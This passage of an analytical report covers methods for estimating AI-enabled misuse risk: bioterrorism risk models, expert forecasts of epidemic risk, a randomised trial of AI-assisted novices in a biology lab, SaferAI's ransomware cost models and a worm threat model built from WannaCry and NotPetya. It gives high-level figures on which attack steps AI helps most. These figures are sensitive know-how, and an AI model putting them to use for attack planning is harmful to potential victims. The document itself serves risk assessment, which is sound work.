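Risk analysts were arguing about such estimates long before chatbots. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised it for mathematical and statistical mistakes, for models far more detailed than the data could support, and for how it represented terrorists' behaviour. The Council concluded that the government should discard the assessment. DHS staff replied that the Council's recommendations rested on "significant scientific and factual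 inaccuracies", but DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

Righetti's six-parameter model avoids the excess detail, but the problem of terrorists' behaviour remains. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods built for reactors and earthquakes fail when the hazard is an attacker who can think. An attacker who knows which attacks the defenders consider most likely may avoid them, making the estimate wrong, or may choose the top-ranked one and make the estimate come true.

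One of their examples shows that secrecy does not solve this. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. Guarding heavily against one plan would save 900,000 of those lives if that plan succeeded, while guarding partly against both would save 800,000 whichever succeeded. Based on these probabilities alone, guarding only against B seems best. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, guarding only against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they did not account for what the attacker could learn. In a later rejoinder, Brown and Cox add that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists'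 knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defend expected losses as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

The objection weakens Righetti's model less than it weakens a plan for guarding ports, because Righetti is not predicting which target an attacker will choose. It still applies to R, because people who hear that AI makes biological attacks easier may become more likely to try one, and Righetti's doubling is only a guess at how many would. No one can check the estimate against experience either, since an event with a 0.15% annual chance would probably not occur for centuries. Righetti acknowledges that analysts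 using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

The best argument for writing the numbers down is that a developer has to make the judgement anyway. A company that releases a model without safeguards has judged the added risk acceptable, whether or not it has estimated it. Explicit numbers also let critics find the weak points. Anyone can see the thirtyfold gap between the two values for R because Righetti published both, whereas a verdict of "moderate risk" would have hidden it.

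How much precision a developer needs depends on the decision. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change what anyone does. Righetti's estimates with AI range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and cheap safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biological requests, would be worth having almost anywhere in that range. Whether to withhold an AI model that could speed up medical research depends on where in the range the true figure lies, which cannot be determined from Righetti's model.

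## Expert forecasts of epidemic risk and a trial that tested the forecasters

Righetti's model estimates the risk of an epidemic by multiplying six numbers, some of which nobody can measure. A shorter method is to ask knowledgeable people to estimate that risk directly, first as things stand and then assuming AI models have reached a stated level of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports what was then the largest such survey on AI and biological weapons.

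### One epidemic and thirteen possible test results

The institute recruited 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

Everyone estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI models had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

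These second estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume something else is true. They combine the two starting points for threat modelling. The outcome is fixed, as when an analyst works back from a catastrophe, while the capability varies, as when an analyst works forward from test results. A developer whose model has reached one of the thirteen results can look up the matching forecast. However, each forecast gives only a single number, without the steps behind it, so critics cannot dispute those steps one by one as they can in Righetti's model.

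| What respondents assumed | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| Models match the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Under the safeguards in the last row, developers would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

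The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world where half of non-experts can make a dangerous virus is much closer to an epidemic than one where models do well on a test, yet the median forecast of epidemic risk is slightly lower for the first. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have considered the test score more alarming. They may have reasoned that a model as good as a team of virologists would also help skilled attackers. But they may instead have given much the same answer to any worrying scenario, regardless of how worrying it was. The institute found increases of similar size for some of the other capabilities, as we would expect if they had.

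### A condition that was already true

Most respondents thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared models with virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the virologists' level by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

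A forecaster who answered consistently should then have moved to the conditional estimate. The original 0.3% is an average over two possibilities:

P(epidemic) = P(result) × P(epidemic, given the result) + P(no result) × P(epidemic, given no result)

If a forecaster gave models a 5% chance of reaching the virologists' level in time, the overall risk estimate would be 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. Once models are known to have reached that level, only the 1.5% applies.

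However, when the institute asked again later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

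The two surveys had different panels, so they can only be compared loosely, but there is a good reason why the jump might not appear. Someone who expects models to match virologists in 2032 and is asked to imagine it happening by 2026 will infer that AI is improving much faster than expected in every way, including ways that matter more to an attacker. The conditional forecast therefore includes the effects of both the capability and the surprise. When o3 reached the threshold, forecasters could see what else had and had not changed, and some may have concluded that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. A developer should not treat the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% as the risk that the capability adds.

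*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, based its conditional forecasts on the general pace of AI progress instead of a test score. The median AI expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. A single surprising benchmark result is less likely to make such a broad condition outdated, but the condition is also much less useful to a developer, who cannot test a single model for the pace of progress.

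### A trial with 153 novices

By 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial that summer to find out, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was a senior author of the paper, and the Frontier Model Forum was among the trial's funders.

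The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, with almost no instructions. Assessors judged whether each sample met a standard fixed in advance, without knowing which group it came from.

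Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main question was how many people would complete all three. The table combines this result with the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
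|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five successes without AI and four with it, so one or two different outcomes could have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

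The trial did make a very large effect unlikely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. Righetti's laboratory threshold, a ten-point rise, falls outside that range, but it applies to science graduates with three months to work.

A smaller benefit is quite plausible. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI came to think less of the AI's help over the weeks.

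The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### Virologists were furthest from the result

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 respondents in their survey to predict them.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
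|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial. The best-scoring fifth included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

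The virologists' main error was to greatly overestimate what novices could do with the internet alone, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply a relative benefit from AI of 1.3, which is the smallest of any row of forecasts in the table and close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. A threat model needs both the baseline and the uplift, and the group that forecasts one best may not be the best at forecasting the other.

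The ranking is uncertain. With groups this small, none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the same order appeared in more than 75% of their simulated resamplings. Participants in a 2026 workshop described by Jackson and colleagues similarly noted that superforecasters can rival specialists at some kinds of estimate. It is still an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much a model helps with a specific step of a cyberattack.

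Superforecasters do not always give lower risk estimates than experts. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, but their median for natural pathogens was slightly higher, at 1% against 0.85%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median AI expert.

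### From the laboratory back to the epidemic

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the trial's results and asked them to forecast epidemic risk again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a modest change, given that most of them had expected AI to help novices a great deal and had just learned that it had not.

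The survey also included hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial in 2026. In a scenario where 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, the median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The risk rises by much less than the skill does. Suppose a share *s* of the risk comes from people whose chance of success grows in proportion to that of the novices in the trial, while the rest of the risk stays the same. A fivefold gain in skill then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4*s*, so a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that *s* is about a third. In another hypothetical question, respondents assumed that 50% of participants succeeded instead of 5%, and their median was 1.3% instead of 0.3%, which gives a similar *s* of about 0.37.

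On this reading, the forecasters attributed about a third of the risk to people like the trial's novices. The rest would come from skilled scientists, states and laboratory accidents, since the survey also counted accidental releases. The calculation is approximate because it uses rounded medians, but it helps explain why the same evidence changes the risk estimate more in Righetti's model, which covers only lone attackers. In that model, a fivefold gain for everyone would multiply the risk by five.

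### What newer models might change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. After learning the results, respondents expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that these forecasts may be too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that required computer analysis and no manual skill. The original data recorded 56 participants in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the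 bottleneck.

The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had settled on an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

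Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had put all of them on a workable path and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who were misled by an AI model may also have been less able in the laboratory. But it matters for any threat model that treats hands-on skill as the barrier, because the next release of an AI model can correct its mistakes, while laboratory practice takes months with or without AI.

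Evidence from 2026 about attack planning, as distinct from laboratory work, is mixed. Amazon compared attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

### Whether anyone can check the forecasts

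Like Righetti's estimate, these epidemic forecasts concern an event too rare for anyone to check who was right. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) discusses a 2008 conference survey in which the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The paper calls such estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable" because there is no historical record to draw on.

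Waiting to see what happens would do little to show which forecast is more accurate. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, someone who said 0.3% will have done barely better than someone who said 1.5%, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%. It would take almost 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

The steps leading to an epidemic can be checked much sooner than the forecasts of the epidemic itself, and the institute has now checked two of them. Respondents predicted that models would match virologists on a test later than they actually did, and were too quick to assume that models would help novices in the laboratory. The first error underestimated models and the second overestimated them, so they do not show whether the epidemic forecasts are too high or too low. They do suggest that respondents misjudged the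 gap between a good test score and practical help.

The reply is limited because choosing forecasters by their accuracy on the trial would have changed the epidemic forecast very little. The 15 respondents who best predicted the trial's results had a median epidemic forecast of 0.18% before they saw those results, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, a small difference beside the 200-fold spread in the panel's forecasts. The trial also provides no evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

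Repeating the trial would at least produce a series of results for scoring forecasters. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker benchmark tests correctly. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost, though it took four people more than a year. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. These harder trials matter more if the forecasters are right that novices account for only about a third of the risk.

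## Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack built from expert estimates

Criminals carry out cyberattacks on companies every day, whereas biological attacks are rare, so analysts of cyberattacks can draw on court cases, surveys of victims and records of ransom payments. They can also later compare their estimates with the actual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that SaferAI, the nonprofit that also graded companies' frameworks, built from such material. Each model estimates the yearly cost of one kind of attack without AI and with AI of a given ability.

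### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly cost

SaferAI's method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, and keep the combinations that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters, such as the number of attackers.
3. Estimate each parameter without AI, to set the baseline.
4. Pick indicators, such as benchmark scores, that carry some information about each parameter.
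5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if an AI model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly damage, using a Monte Carlo simulation like Righetti's.

The formula resembles Righetti's formula for epidemics:

damage per year = N × A × P × D

N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. Keeping N and A separate lets analysts distinguish AI that brings in new criminals from AI that helps existing ones work faster.

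To estimate P, SaferAI starts with the 14 attacker objectives in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and keeps those where failure would stop the attack. It then multiplies together the chances of achieving each one, given that the previous one was achieved.

Four cybersecurity experts helped to choose the nine scenarios:

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms and regional banks | Invoice fraud by email |
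| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with $1 million | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding a service until it fails |
| About ten professionals with $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
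| About ten professionals with $1 million | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level institution | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level institution | Multi-state power company | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

All nine models measure harm in dollars, so they would not count deaths caused by a power cut separately. They also assume that attackers can use an AI model that has no effective safeguards.

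### A ransomware gang without AI

In the most fully documented scenario, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They steal each firm's data, lock its files, and demand a ransom to restore access and keep the data private.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such gangs by starting with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size. Of the gangs that do, they assume that 40% both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten.

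They estimate the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways: about 150 from the hours it can work, 350 from the record of past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They settle on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

An attempt can fail at any of nine steps. The hardest is running malicious code on the victim's machines, which has a 50% chance of success. The next hardest are getting in (60%), moving to other machines (65%) and gaining higher access rights (70%). The other five range from 80% to 90%. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives the whole attempt a 6.4% chance of success.

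A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, adding $165,000 to the average cost. The yearly damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000, or about $104 million. Murray and colleagues round the cost to $0.8 million and get $102 million.

As a check, they scale the gangs' ransom income up to the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime. The total is about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. The check does not cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

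### Turning a benchmark score into a parameter

Ideally, each step of the attack would have its own test. SaferAI examined about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark answers. It kept two: Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Meta also uses, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies paid people to report.

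SaferAI ranks the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For Cybench it uses the time the fastest human team took, and for BountyBench it combines several rankings made by a language model. It then asks experts to imagine an AI model that can do a particular task and every easier one.

Real AI models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best agent with published BountyBench results had found five of the flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking of 47. Those positions add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to do the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. The agent had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

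Some of the links between benchmarks and parameters are also weak. BountyBench informs the estimates for gaining access, which is reasonable because its tasks involve breaking into real software. Cybench informs the estimates of how often victims pay and how much, on the grounds that its code-breaking puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

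### How nine specialists made their estimates

The experts followed a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. These last two steps repeat until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

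SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol, named after its four stages:

- Investigate: each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
- Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and question one another's reasoning.
- Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
- Aggregate: the organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so the experts do not have to agree.

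For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For example, an expert might put a gang's chance of breaking in at 70%, with a range of 50% to 85%, and be 80% confident in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The organisers then fit a probability distribution to each three-point estimate.

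SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten parameters of the ransomware model at five levels of difficulty. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. The exercise took eight weeks, cost about $10,000, and covered only one of the nine scenarios.

The experts' discussion brought out reasons that a benchmark could not reveal. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the main barrier to renting ransomware is gaining other criminals' trust. One criminal service had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could adapt old ransomware code instead of using such services. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Several abilities used to improve together as AI models grew, but reinforcement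 learning has made it easier to build a model that excels at technical work but writes no better than before.

The experts expressed uncertainty unevenly. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38, and was 0.08 for one expert. Another expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-aided attackers that was a third of it.

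### Language models on the panel

Repeating the exercise for eight more scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The researchers prompted it to answer as five specialists, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and at most 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human panel expected AI to increase total damage much more than the simulated panel did, in places by over ten times as much. SaferAI also used slightly different tasks to define "late 2025" AI for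 the two panels, so the comparison is less exact.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts more thoroughly, though Fritz also worked on SaferAI's models, so the two studies are not fully independent. They first had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models predict an AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark from other agents' scores, a problem with known answers. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the simulated experts had been relying on information they already had about the agents.

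Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. The simulated panels again matched the humans well on probabilities and less well on counts. Their estimates of ransom payments were also surprisingly low. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those victims pay $550,000 on average. In their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts had started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

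Simulated experts are less useful for measuring uncertainty. In the benchmark test, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Giving them different personas also added little variety. After one round of feedback, estimates from two personas on the same language model differed by half a percentage point on average, while estimates from the same persona on two different language models differed by 4.4 points. Researchers who want a range of opinion would do better to vary the language model than the persona.

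Agreement with humans also has limited value when nobody knows whether the humans are right. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels' answers to the same questions about malware differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only five points, so it must have differed much more from the second.

### The same gang with AI

The table compares the baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values. Four of the nine steps keep their baseline chances of success because SaferAI did not ask anyone to re-estimate steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

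| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that exhausts both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this attack | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Damage per year, by multiplication | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

With the AI of late 2025, the damage is 2.4 times the baseline. Five small gains multiplied together made a successful attack 63% more likely. The largest was in the chance of running malicious code, which rose from 50% to 61%, while the chance of getting in rose only from 60% to 66%.

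SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide an increase among the parameters. When parameters are multiplied together, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, so a parameter that quadruples has twice the share of one that doubles. By that rule, the higher chance of success accounts for 57% of the rise in the second column and the extra gangs for 21%. In the third column, the extra gangs account for 34%.

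These products leave out the experts' uncertainty. In SaferAI's simulation, each trial picks one simulated expert at random and draws every parameter from that expert's ranges, so that one expert's optimism or pessimism affects the whole calculation. After 100,000 trials, the 90% range for yearly damage with late-2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. All four parameters contribute similar amounts of uncertainty, so estimating any one of them more precisely would not narrow the range much.

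The simulation's most likely figure is $103 million, almost the same as the published baseline of $102 million, but this doesn't mean AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. SaferAI calculated the baseline by multiplying the most likely values together, and when ranges are wide and lopsided, the most likely product can be far below that result. It is fairer to compare the $103 million with the simulation's figure for AI that exhausts both benchmarks, which is $196 million.

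The AI of late 2025 increased the average damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The amateur email fraudster gained most, because AI models could already write personalised messages and research targets. The parameter that contributed most to the change varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that a shortage of infrastructure and the fear of arrest would still limit how often criminals attacked. AI also did not clearly help the ransomware gangs shift to larger firms.

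In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be from 1 to 55. The average is then 16. If an expert agrees that 10 is most likely but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average drops to 10, which is more than a third lower even though the best guess hasn't changed. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline in this way. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact figures to make decisions yet.

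### Whether 2026 models have exhausted the benchmarks

SaferAI chose benchmarks on which AI still had room to improve, so that its risk models would also cover future AI. There is almost no room left on Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the challenges it attempted in late 2025, and by the summer of 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had solved 97% when allowed ten tries at each. SaferAI's definition sets a somewhat higher standard, reliable success on the first try.

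BountyBench is harder to judge. The best result SaferAI could use was 12.5%, and the benchmark's public leaderboard already lacked newer AI models. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that this year's models would do far better on BountyBench, but ExploitBench is a different test.

The ransomware model depends much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. If only the parameters linked to Cybench move to their final values, the estimated yearly damage rises from $246 million to $263 million. Almost all of the remaining rise to $555 million depends on BountyBench, which informs the estimates for the number of gangs, their attempts and the early steps of the attack. A perfect Cybench score is therefore weak evidence that the estimates in the table's third column apply.

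Once AI models reach the top score on both benchmarks, SaferAI's mapping will give the same damage estimate for every later model, however capable. The researchers plan to add other indicators, including attacks on simulated networks and reports of real incidents.

### One direct question or fifty small ones

An expert who has studied a new AI model closely could directly estimate how much damage it will do in a year. Critics of SaferAI's approach suspect that this estimate would be at least as accurate as one made by multiplying fifty answers about benchmark tasks, especially for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores were a poor guide to its likely effect on the world.

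A direct estimate can include things that the formula leaves out. Firms may improve their defences after a costly year, and software makers may use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Criminals also respond to incentives, but nothing in the formula connects the number of gangs to their profits. In the table above, a gang's yearly ransom income rises from $2.1 million to about $4.7 million with late-2025 AI, while the number of gangs grows by only a fifth. The experts had reasons to expect few newcomers, but they estimated the number of gangs separately from the profits. Defenders' reactions could matter just as much, since firms would cancel the whole increase if they fixed known flaws quickly enough to cut a gang's chance of getting in from 66% to 28%.

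SaferAI's researchers accept that treating attackers and defenders as static is probably the method's biggest weakness. They could add links between parameters, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the results worse. They doubt that asking experts directly how attackers and defenders would react would solve the problem, because people may be no better at working this out in their heads.

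They also defend the small questions because their experts found them easier to answer, and because some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that people judge better when they break a problem into parts. A defender also couldn't tell from a single total which step to strengthen. The critics reply that agreement on the parts can be misleading. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the analysts chose for them.

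SaferAI answers that experts may disagree about the total because they are imagining different attacks. The confusion over ransom payments gives this some support, because if simulated experts could misread a question about one payment, a question about a year's damage leaves far more room for misunderstanding. But the confusion does not show that the formula is right, and SaferAI has not yet asked one panel both kinds of question. It hopes to do so and to use the direct answers to correct the detailed models.

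Data on real losses could eventually help settle the dispute. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage deserves review if yearly records show no rise. Smaller effects would be harder to detect. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment more than doubled in one year and halved the next, so a 2.4-fold rise caused by AI could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary changes in the ransomware business.

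## A threat scenario built from past computer worms

SaferAI's experts had to imagine how AI would change each step of a cyberattack. Past events sometimes provide firmer evidence, when a capability that few people had suddenly became available to many. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) builds a threat model around one such event. Righetti also wrote the epidemic model described earlier.

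A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, and counted only the economic damage.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

By 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency used it for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, and on 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch (a software update) that fixed the flaw. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, when many users had not yet installed the patch.

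The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May and infected about 230,000 computers in some seven hours. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. A security researcher noticed that the worm checked for a particular web address and stopped encrypting files if it found a page there. Nobody owned the address, so the researcher registered it for a small fee and largely halted the attack. The US later charged three North Koreans with making the worm.

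NotPetya appeared on 27 June. Russian state hackers had tampered with an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian companies used, and the worm spread from there through each company's internal network. It infected roughly 670,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. It also reached multinational firms, such as the shipping company Maersk, through their Ukrainian offices. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their data.

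Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever. The NotPetya figure rests mainly on an academic study that found $9.1 billion in losses among eight large firms and their customers. That study omits Ukrainian victims but counts sales that rival firms may have picked up. A cruder method, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives $2.6 billion.

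### The leak as a natural experiment

The Shadow Brokers leak was a kind of natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition while most others stay the same, so researchers can look for its effect. The leak removed one obstacle for every attacker at once, and two destructive worms followed within eleven weeks. Halstead and Righetti count no other data-damaging worm since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion. If two attacks were timed at random between 2009 and 2025, the chance of both falling in the three months after the leak would be about 1 in 5,000.

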